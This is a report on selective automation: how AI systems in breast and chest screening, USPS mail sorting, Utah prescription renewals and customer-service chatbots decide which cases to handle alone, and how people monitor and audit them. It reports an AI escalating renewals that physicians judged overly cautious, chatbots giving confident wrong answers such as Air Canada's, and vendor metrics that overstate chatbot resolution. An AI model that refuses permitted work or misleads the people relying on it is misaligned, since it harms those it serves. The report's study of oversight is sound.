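*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial, now under way, that takes a similar approach. It plans to include 700,000 women at 30 sites and tests whether software can replace the second reader. In GEMINI, a British study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI could save even less work. Two people read every mammogram, and the AI could only prompt senior readers to look again at a woman they had decided not to recall. If the AI missed a cancer, the woman was no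 worse off than under ordinary screening.

### AITIC, a test of leaving mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, is the closest test of AI-only reading. It included 31,301 women and used Transpara, the same software as MASAI. It compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI classified low-risk exams as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial's registration, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, specified during recruitment that only exams with a Transpara score above 7 would go to radiologists.

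Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results, which appeared in March 2026:

| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk exams |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |

Across all the women, the AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. Roughly one recall in eight led to a cancer diagnosis under either strategy, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones. Still, a 15% rise in recalls would mean noticeably more work for a programme short of staff for follow-up tests.

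As with AutoPap, the extra cancers can't have come from the cases the machine cleared. Radiologists found them in the third of exams they read with the AI's help. The gain from this assistance therefore outweighed any loss from leaving the other exams unread. To measure that loss alone, the trial would have needed to compare the strategy with AI-assisted reading of every exam. A hospital whose radiologists already use AI support can't assume that clearing exams would bring any further benefit.

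The gain also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, detection and recall stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

ScreenPoint Medical, the software's maker, says on its page *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that every exam in AITIC also had the standard double reading. This kept any woman from depending on the AI alone and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same exams. Like the silent trial of chest X-rays, AITIC therefore estimated the effect of AI-only decisions without putting them into practice.

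When radiologists read a mammogram for cancer, they may also notice that the image is blurred or that part of the breast is missing. Nobody would notice these faults on an unread exam. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the trial's researchers say a programme should have automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI in place before it leaves a large share of exams unread.

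## Systems in daily use: mail, chest X-rays, mammograms and prescriptions

In most of the trials just described, people also read the cases that the machine cleared, which let the researchers count its mistakes. An operator who wants to save labour has to give up that second reading. The US Postal Service (USPS) gave it up in the 1990s, when it was handling far more cases than any hospital does.

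### Thirty years of unreadable addresses

When a sorting machine can't read an address, it sends a picture of the envelope to a remote encoding centre, where a person types in the missing information. A sorter then receives a barcode electronically and applies it to the letter. This lets machines continue to sort the letter, according to USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations*.

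The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years there were 55. The table combines figures from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) and USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*, written for the first centre's thirtieth anniversary. The last figure for images is an estimate that applies the daily average of 2.3 million to every day of the year.

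| | 1997 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Images keyed in the year | 19 billion | 2 billion | about 840 million |
| Staff at the remaining centre | – | over 1,600 | over 730 |
| Addresses that machines could read | fewer than half | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | about 99% |

The number of images fell by about 96%. Better recognition explains much of this drop, and USPS gave it as the reason for closing 30 centres between September 1999 and the end of 2001. People also sent fewer handwritten letters.

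The Salt Lake City centre, which handles mail left for people, was supposed to run for ten years but has run for more than thirty, partly because USPS kept giving the keyers new kinds of mail. They now handle parcels, large envelopes and change-of-address forms as well as letters. An operator that automates easy cases well will often go on to harder ones, which leads to more cases being passed to people.

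Handing an address to a keyer costs very little. A keyer often needs little more than a second for an image and gets through about 6,500 a day, or one every four or five seconds over an eight-hour shift. If an hour of keying cost $30 and a misdirected letter cost $1, a handover would cost about 4 cents, and Chow's rule would set the threshold at 96%. The threshold can be that high even though mistakes do little harm, because a handover costs far less than a mistake.

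The keyer works from the same image the machine processed and needs no other information. The machine also passes on whatever it could read, which saves keystrokes. In the early years, keyers had to change terminals to work on another city's mail, but later any keyer could take an image from anywhere in the country. This pooling evens out the workload but has drawbacks. The centre's manager called it a single point of failure for the whole country, and before Christmas 2015 many keyers worked 12-hour days, six days a week.

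Each keyed answer also records the correct reading of an address that the machine could not read. Engineers can use these answers to train and test the next version. The answers don't cover addresses that the machine misread with high confidence, but those mistakes tend to be noticed because someone receives a letter meant for somebody else, whereas a patient whose tumour the software missed gets no such signal.

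### ChestLink: licensed to work alone, but often supervised

ChestLink, the chest X-ray software from the Danish, Finnish and Birmingham replays, received its European certification in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, the EU's second-highest risk class. Sectra, a Swedish medical-imaging company, completed its purchase of the software's maker in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. The software signs off normal films, ranks the others by priority for radiologists and marks any of 75 findings, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*.

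Before a new site gets automatic reports, Oxipit runs the software on the site's own X-rays and reports, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate what share of the normal films it could clear with high certainty. After installation, the company evaluates the results again before letting the software work alone, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. Sectra recommends the fully automatic version for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one. Testing on local films is sensible because coverage depends heavily on the patients. But the seller does much of the testing, so a hospital would be wise to keep back some films and have its own staff check the results.

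Oxipit advertises that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. In the replays described earlier, it cleared 8.5% of films in Denmark, about 12% of the smaller Birmingham set, about 11% of the larger one and 18% in Finland, so only the Finnish result falls within the advertised range.

Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses the software for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Most of them are presumably healthy, which helps the software decide a large share of cases itself. The clinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, though not all are for check-ups. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that healthy patients can go home quickly, but does not specify whether a radiologist still looks at their X-rays.

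Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and still has a physician validate every result. In a case study published by the company, the hospital tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films and found that it could report 15% to 20% of them as normal, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes a doctor three to four minutes. Clearing 15% to 20% of them would save at most 170 to 310 hours a year, since normal films take less time than average. The hospital is considering accepting a slightly lower sensitivity, which would let ChestLink clear many more films.

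While physicians check every film, Leiden can still benefit by putting suspicious ones at the front of the queue. This may speed up treatment, but it doesn't reduce the number of films physicians check.

The independent Danish and Birmingham studies used stored X-rays that people had also reported on, so they can't show how often ChestLink's mistakes harm patients or how soon a hospital would notice them.

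### Vara: sending a whole site back to human reading

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The certification covers organised screening programmes and excludes women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads every exam that the software doesn't clear. Other specialities automated diagnosis earlier. In 2018 the US authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them.

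Vara bases its case largely on PRAIM, a German study in which radiologists found cancer in only 0.017% of the exams that the software had labelled normal. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for automatic clearing, because two radiologists still read every exam. Vara has also not named the organisation that assessed its application.

Vara gives much of the credit for the certification to its monitoring system, ATMON. The company says ATMON tracks the software's operating point at each site (its balance between missed cancers and false alarms), along with changes in equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If these move outside set limits, ATMON sends every case at the site to people until the problem is solved, so it applies selective automation to the site as a whole.

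Such a system should detect some faults quickly. Suppose the software normally clears 57% of exams, as it did in PRAIM, and a new scanner raises that to 65%. A thousand exams would be enough to show that the change was not due to chance.

A rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. In a programme of 100,000 women, clearing 57% of exams with PRAIM's miss rate would miss about 10 cancers that radiologists would have caught. If that number doubled to 20, the programme would find about 650 cancers instead of 660. A total of that size commonly varies by about 25 by chance, so the detection rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Vara can compare its results with cancers that doctors diagnose later, but those take months or years to appear.

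Returning to human reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software has been clearing 57% of exams, switching it off more than doubles the number that people must read. A programme that has reduced its staff would have to either delay results or keep using software it no longer trusts.

Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt automatic clearing immediately, because each country's guidelines have to allow it first. The certification gives the people who write those guidelines an actual product to consider.

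### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Prescriptions differ from scans because the patient can answer questions. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health-technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", which temporarily exempts companies from certain laws while they test a product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the Doctronic programme the first state-approved one in the US in which an AI takes part in such medical decisions.

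A patient pays $4, chooses from about 190 medicines and answers questions about their health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It can't prescribe a new medicine, change the treatment or renew controlled drugs.

#### When the software must call a doctor

According to Medical Economics (2026), the software escalates a request if it is uncertain or finds a new warning sign, a possible drug interaction or another reason the patient should not take the medicine. The patient can then have a free video visit with a physician. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, according to Healthesystems.

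Most of these triggers are particular facts, not low confidence scores. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed more of them in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent or planned operations and certain other medicines. A single "yes" would send the request to a physician. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

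A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, covers psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI immediately passes the case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

Rules like these are easy to inspect, and a doctor can judge whether each one makes sense. But they can use only the information the software has. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), found no public evidence that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

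The AI office's main answer is that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But its own memorandum calls for a blood test before patients continue on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. Nonalgorithmic names two more listed medicines that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

The office is more convincing when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals without looking closely at recent results, and Utah's pharmacists may give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records alone. Requiring the AI to have a full medical record would hold it to a stricter standard than some of these doctors and pharmacists meet. Delay can also do harm, because people may stop taking a medicine while they wait for a doctor. The office cites an estimate that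 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Under Chow's rule, the harm counted against a handover would here include the risk that the patient goes without treatment.

But the office admits that a full record is most useful for patients with long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can often make up for missing records by seeing the patient. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and asking those who decline for a reason.

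#### What the first renewals showed

The pilot has three phases. In the first, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that this phase would last until the system had renewed 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes. In the second, according to Healthesystems, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes to the pharmacy, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10%. In the third, Doctronic checks a random sample.

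Even if the first phase produced 250 renewals in a class without a mistake, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that the class's error rate is below 1.2%. Another 1,000 renewals in the same class without a mistake would lower that bound to about 0.24%.

The first phase has not been perfect. Fierce Healthcare reports these results from the first five months, as judged by Doctronic's own physicians:

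| The AI's recommendation | Share of requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% appropriate, 9% needed more information |
| Escalate | 28% | 69% appropriate, 31% overly cautious |

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Counting approval by either physician as agreement raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. As in the Finnish X-ray study, only disagreements got a second opinion, so the second review could only improve the AI's result. If a renewal that a physician would not have approved counts as an error, selective risk was 9% by the first physician's judgment and 3% when approval by either was enough.

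A doctor who disagrees with the system, for example by wanting another blood test, has not necessarily prevented any harm. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months into the pilot, describes disagreements ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases.

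About 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. If the adjusted system approved only those unnecessarily escalated requests, coverage would rise from 72% to 81%. It would probably also approve some requests that did need a physician, and the company would have to measure how many.

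The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. The earlier figure of 72% probably leaves out requests that never reached a recommendation, for example because the patient gave up or wanted a medicine that wasn't on the list. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state.

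Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), although early headlines had said that no doctor was required. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by September, so at most two of the nine drug classes can have reached 250. The agreement lasts 12 months and may well expire before the AI has renewed many prescriptions alone.

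In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot to be suspended. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

### How many cleared cases to audit

Hospitals usually find reporting mistakes through discrepancy audits, in which one radiologist checks another's reports. These audits can't check films that no radiologist has reported, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random sample of the films the AI has called normal. They think relying on staff to report incidents is not enough, because hospitals report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

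The audit has to be large. Suppose the software normally misses disease in 0.1% of the cases it clears, and the operator wants to know if that rate doubles. The operator reads *n* cleared cases and raises an alarm on finding *a* or more misses. Two conditions fix these numbers:

- at a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of *a* or more misses is at most 5%, which limits false alarms;
- at a miss rate of 0.2%, the chance of *a* or more misses is at least 90%, which makes a real doubling hard to overlook.

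The smallest audit that satisfies both has about 12,400 cases, with an alarm at 19 misses. The operator should expect about 12 misses if nothing has changed and 25 if the rate has doubled. With an 80% chance of detection instead of 90%, about 9,100 cases would do. Bigger changes take far fewer:

| Miss rate rises from 0.1% to | Cleared cases to audit | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12,400 | 19 misses |
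| 0.3% | 3,900 | 8 misses |
| 0.5% | 1,340 | 4 misses |
| 1% | 530 | 3 misses |

At Leiden, ChestLink would clear at most 4,600 films a year. Even if radiologists reread all of them, which would cancel the saving, they would need almost three years to reach 12,400. In Birmingham, the software cleared just under 15,000 of the 140,000 films from one year that it could process, so an audit of 10% of cleared films would take more than eight years to reach that number. A single hospital can therefore expect to notice a tenfold rise within months, but not a doubling.

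By pooling audits of 620 films each, 20 hospitals could detect a doubling that affected them all, such as one caused by a faulty software update. A problem with one hospital's scanner would barely change the average, so each hospital would also have to watch its own results for large changes.

These numbers are correct only if the auditor never overlooks anything. The hospital reports in the first Danish study identified only 72% of the abnormal films. If auditors found the same share of the AI's misses, the operator would need about 17,000 cases to detect a doubling. The number could be higher, because the abnormalities that software misses may also be hard for people to see. Operators who check the running total every month, instead of once at the end, will get more false alarms unless they raise the alarm threshold.

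An operator can find more misses with the same effort by auditing mainly the cleared cases just below the threshold. In the MAVARIC trial, disease was about six times as common among the least suspicious slides that FocalPoint left for people as among those it marked for filing, which suggests that risk rises quickly near the cut-off. But an audit of borderline cases alone would overlook mistakes that the software makes with complete confidence, such as missing a kind of tumour it has no category for, so some of the audited cases should still be chosen at random.

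Later diagnoses provide a further check that takes no reading time. A hospital can search its records for patients who had a "normal" report from the AI and then developed lung cancer, and re-examine their original films. This finds mistakes that an auditor would also have made, though too late to help those patients.

### What the law allows

A European certificate allows a company to sell a device for a stated purpose, but national rules still govern who may make a medical decision. This is why ChestLink can be certified to work alone and still need a doctor's approval in Leiden.

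Britain's radiation rules require every imaging study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and a human operator must sign the final report. Nash and colleagues conclude that reporting without a person is currently illegal in the UK. The rules also define a report as a clinical evaluation that covers what the findings mean for the patient, which would remain an obstacle even if the signature requirement were removed. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but software that analyses only the image can't identify that need because it doesn't have the patient's history or symptoms.

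Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts automation by letting people refuse a decision that a computer makes alone if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Nash and colleagues count a diagnosis among such decisions, so a hospital would need to let patients opt out. Selective automation makes this fairly simple, since the hospital can add these patients' cases to those that already go to a radiologist. Opt-outs could still greatly reduce coverage. In one survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed AI working autonomously.

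The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices. The Next Web reports that this requirement will not apply to such devices until 2 August 2028. Vara argues that the ATMON monitoring system already meets it by alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. Under that reading, people must oversee the system as a whole but need not see each case. A stricter reading that required a person to approve every result would rule out selective automation, because it would save no readings.

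Under US state and federal law, only licensed professionals can prescribe. Utah could allow Doctronic's pilot only because the state's regulatory sandbox lets officials waive state rules for a limited time.

### Who answers for a missed case

When a doctor renews the wrong medicine, the patient can hold a named clinician responsible, a board can take away the doctor's licence and an insurer can pay. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* contrast this with automated renewal, where responsibility could fall on the developer, the physician who reviewed an earlier batch of renewals, the state agency, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms.

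The instructions for most radiology AI make the professional who uses it responsible for the resulting decisions. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how this could apply when no professional has seen the case. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital.

A good argument for holding the manufacturer liable is that it built the model, knows most about its weaknesses and can protect patients at every site with one correction. But the hospital decides which patients' scans go through the software, may influence the threshold and controls the audits. It is also best placed to notice if a new scanner makes the results worse. A contract could divide the liability, with the manufacturer paying for faults in the software and the hospital for using it on unsuitable patients or neglecting the audits. Proving which of these caused a particular miss would be difficult,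 so both would need records of the software's version, its threshold and its score for each case.

Courts have given little guidance so far. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health-law professor Michelle Mello says courts have mostly not been asked to decide such cases yet. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, and its agreement with Utah leaves patients free to seek legal remedies. But in the terms of service that the state's AI office reviewed in May, the company denied that it could be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice provision and lifting the cap for prescription renewals.

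Such a cap also gives a company less reason to be cautious. Suppose a wrong renewal does $50,000 of harm and a physician's review costs $20. If the company pays for all the harm, under Chow's rule it should escalate every request on which the AI is less than 99.96% sure. If it pays only $200, the threshold falls to 90%, and patients bear the rest of the harm.

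## Customer service: company figures, surveys and disputes

Most people are more likely to encounter selective automation in a customer-service chat than in a clinic. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that most businesses now use chatbots as their main way of handling consumers' concerns. Mistakes are hard to count because customers may close the chat window both when they have what they needed and when they have given up.

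### What makes a support system hand over

Intercom sells customer-service software, including an AI agent called Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for companies that use Intercom, Fin passes a conversation to an employee if it can't resolve the question, if the customer asks for a person or shows frustration, or if one of the company's own rules applies. A company can also send whole topics to people before Fin answers, and Fin stops answering when it reaches a usage limit, according to a notice on Fin's support site.

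Few of these triggers measure the AI's uncertainty. A usage limit reflects only the budget. A rule that sends every disputed charge to a person applies whether or not the AI would have been right. It reflects how serious an error on that topic would be, which Chow's rule also takes into account.

Support systems typically search the company's help articles and give the model the passages that look relevant. If the search finds nothing, the question is probably unlike those the company prepared for, so a failed search is a rough measure of uncertainty. But the search may return an outdated article, or one about a different product, and the model can then give a fluent wrong answer without triggering a handover to a person.

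Customers may ask for a person because they doubt the answer, or just because they preferred a person from the start. Frustration is evidence that something has already gone wrong. Neither signal helps detect a plausible wrong answer, because the customer has to notice the problem first.

Only a confidence score directly estimates the chance that an answer is wrong. Intercom's lists of handover reasons don't mention a confidence threshold, although Fin may use one to judge that it can't answer. A company could reduce errors by raising such a threshold and accepting lower coverage. If it relies on topic rules instead, it has to work out which subjects produce errors and write a rule for each.

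### How 70% deflection can mean 42% resolution

Deflection means a contact ends without reaching a human agent, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. Containment is almost the same, but usually covers only contacts that entered the automated system, so people who phoned an employee directly don't count. Resolution means the problem was solved. Sophie Wilson (2026), in *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*, warns that a containment rate can hide customers who gave up or couldn't find a way to reach a person.

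Here are 1,000 invented contacts with one support system:

| What happened | Contacts |
|---|---|
| A person took over | 300 |
| The AI solved the problem | 420 |
| The customer gave up | 130 |
| The customer came back later with the same problem | 120 |
| The customer believed a wrong answer | 30 |

The company can truthfully report 70% deflection, though the AI solved only 42% of the problems it was given. In the terms used for scans and insurance claims, coverage is 70%, and selective risk is 40% because 280 of the 700 contacts the AI kept ended badly.

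The company could also publish figures in between. It would get 58% by subtracting the customers who came back, and 45% if it could also identify and subtract those who gave up. The last 30 customers will stay in the total until they discover the mistake, and some never will.

Repeated contacts also distort the deflection rate, because each attempt counts separately. If a customer tries the chatbot three times without success and reaches an employee on the fourth attempt, the company records three deflections and one handover, which is a 75% deflection rate for a problem the AI never solved. Counting problems instead of contacts would avoid this, but the company would have to recognise when a chat and a later phone call are about the same problem.

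Many customers who leave without saying whether they got help have found their answer, and some who come back have a new question. The true resolution rate therefore lies between the share of customers who confirm that they got help and the share who stop asking.

### What Intercom counts as a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, so it has had to define "resolution". According to Sher, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom counts both kinds.

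Intercom's rules exclude some unresolved conversations from its count of resolutions but include others. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom doesn't count a resolution, because Fin's last message was not an answer. If the customer returns to the same conversation later, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill, even in a later billing period. But a frustrated customer who reads the answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution. So does one who asks for a person but goes quiet when prompted for more information, if the company has turned on that prompt. The deduction applies only when the customer returns to the same conversation, so one who gives up on the chat and telephones instead may still count as a resolution.

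This pricing gives Intercom a reason to prefer that dissatisfied customers leave silently rather than reach an employee. It earns $0.99 if they leave, and nothing if Fin detects their frustration and hands the conversation over. Intercom does escalate by default when it detects frustration, and it would presumably lose clients if it annoyed their customers. Still, a missed handover harms the client rather than Intercom.

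Intercom has since moved from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes". These include some handovers, where Fin completes a procedure that the company designed to end with an employee. The number of billed outcomes therefore no longer shows how many conversations Fin handled alone, although Sher says the change does not affect the resolution rate.

#### Which conversations go into the rate

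Anthropic, whose Claude models power Intercom's Fin, reports an average resolution rate of 51% "out of the box" in its case study *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*. CallSphere, which sells its own voice agent, puts the 2026 average at 67% and treats it as an industry benchmark. It also calls Intercom's definition of a resolution conservative, which is hard to accept because the definition counts silence after an answer as success.

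The 86% in the title of Anthropic's case study is the best result for any single customer. The case study describes it both as a resolution rate and as a share of the customer's support volume, which are equal only if Fin takes part in every conversation.

In July 2026 the denominator changed. Fin's resolution rate used to cover every conversation in which it was active. It now leaves out those in which Fin had no opportunity to answer, for example because a topic rule sent the customer to an employee. The notice illustrates this with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin resolved 250:

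| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that count as involving Fin | 750 | 500 |
| Resolution rate | 33% | 50% |
| Resolved, as a share of all conversations | 25% | 25% |

The new rate is a reasonable measure of how Fin performs when it is able to answer, and Intercom has been open about the change. But a company comparing its June and August rates could see a large improvement even if no more customers got help.

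The new method also gives a company a higher resolution rate if it keeps hard topics away from Fin. Suppose the company in the example writes rules that send its 250 hardest conversations to people, and Fin had been resolving only 25 of them. Its resolution rate rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of all conversations that it resolves falls from 25% to 22.5%. That might well be a good decision, because it spares 225 people a useless exchange, but the higher rate doesn't mean that the AI has become almost twice as capable.

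#### One customer's recount

A company using Fin checked its own tickets and posted the result on Intercom's forum, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks, and Intercom's software marked 16 of them as resolved. The company read the conversations and found that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. The post puts the true resolution rate at 12.5%, but the remaining 7 tickets out of 40 make it 17.5%.

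With 9 failures in a sample of only 16 conversations, the share of false resolutions at that company could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The company may also be unusual, because people who are happy with their software rarely post recounts of it. The recount is useful mainly because it shows that the assumed resolutions can be wrong often enough to make a company's reports unusable, and that reading 16 conversations is enough to detect this.

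Like Intercom, SparrowDesk, another seller of support software, counts a customer's silence as a resolution. It assumes a resolution if the customer leaves after the AI's last response and there is no further exchange for 24 hours, and it applies the same test even after a customer writes "thank you". That is a sensible precaution for a forgotten password, but a customer whose refund is due in five working days can't know within 24 hours whether the answer was right.

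### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made the best-known claims for AI in customer service. In February 2024 it published results from the first month of an assistant built on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's summary, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. The summary also reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as with human agents, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Customers could still choose a live agent, according to Chain Store Age.

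The two-thirds of chats could include conversations that the assistant began and a person finished, which Fin's dashboard would report separately from those the assistant finished itself. If 700 people each worked 160 hours in the month, they would have had just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, so the figure of 700 agents does not mean that each conversation replaced 11 minutes of somebody's work. Human agents may have been handling several chats at once, or the assistant may have received mostly quick questions.

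The drop in repeat inquiries is the most useful figure on the list because it helps show whether the answers worked. It would be stronger evidence if Klarna had also counted the customers who gave up, since they don't make repeat inquiries either.

Klarna then shrank from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year through attrition and hoped to reach 2,000, according to Finextra. By December 2024 it had stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI version of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Klarna was then preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

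In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was trialling an "Uber-type" arrangement in which staff log in and work remotely. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. Sophie Wilson reports that Siemiatkowski also said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

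Klarna's AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries in 2025, according to CX Dive, the same share as in its first month. If there were still a few thousand outsourced agents left to replace, the assistant had never come close to doing the whole job. Klarna kept this automation and changed how it handled the remaining third of inquiries. It had been cutting costs there too, and found that those customers needed better help than they were getting.

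In November 2025 Klarna raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time agents and said it had saved $60 million. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, told CX Dive that the company had earlier "overpivoted" on AI. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since late 2022 while revenue had grown 104%, and credited AI-enabled productivity. The headcount figure covers the whole company, including engineers and marketers, and probably excludes outsourced agents. Klarna now describes its approach as a dual track of AI and high-quality human support. *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in November on the company's newest assistant, which helps a small group of users with shopping, returns and bookings.

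These statements, made over almost two years, describe how much work the assistant does and how much money it saves. They don't give a rate of wrong answers or define a solved problem, so nobody outside Klarna can work out the assistant's selective risk.

### What a survey or a follow-up could add

Most of the published figures for Fin and Klarna come from companies with a commercial interest in good results. Intercom sells Fin, Anthropic and OpenAI sell the underlying models, and Klarna was seeking investors. The figures may still be accurate, but each company chose which measure to publish, and a company whose deflection rate looked better than its resolution rate would have an obvious reason to publish the deflection rate.

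Satisfaction scores come from customers, but they leave out people who don't answer, and someone who has given up on a chatbot may not stay to rate it. They can also be unfair to human agents when the AI gets the easier questions. Suppose people satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones. If an AI takes all the easy questions and satisfies 70% of those customers, it will score higher than the agents, who are left with the hard questions, even though they would have satisfied 90% of the AI's customers. Klarna's claim that satisfaction with its assistant was on par with human agents has this problem if the assistant received the easier inquiries.

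A survey of the general public can reach customers who gave up on getting help, so it is a good way to find out how many have felt trapped by a chatbot or want a way to reach a person. It is less suited to measuring one system's error rate, because people remember bad experiences better than uneventful successes, mix up companies, and can't report a wrong answer they still believe.

A field study could measure the outcome itself. A company might take a random 5% of the contacts its AI would normally keep and send them straight to a person. Two weeks later, it would check the accounts in both groups to see whether the refund had arrived and whether the customer had contacted the company again by any route. Random selection matters because some problems have no solution that the customer will like, such as a refund that the policy forbids, and those shouldn't count against the AI if a person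 would have failed too. The net false omission rate makes the same allowance for cancers that radiologists would have missed.

A simpler follow-up is inexpensive. If a company contacts 400 randomly chosen customers whose conversations ended with the AI, and they all answer, it will know its resolution rate to within about 5 percentage points. This small sample is enough because failures in customer service are common, while an audit of cleared X-rays takes thousands of cases because misses are so rare. A company that doesn't know its true resolution rate has therefore probably not tried very hard to measure it.

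### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Wrong answers that customers believe are the hardest failures to count. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

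That was wrong, because Air Canada didn't accept applications after the journey. The chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that explained this. Moffatt relied on the answer and bought a flight to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a flight back for 845.38.

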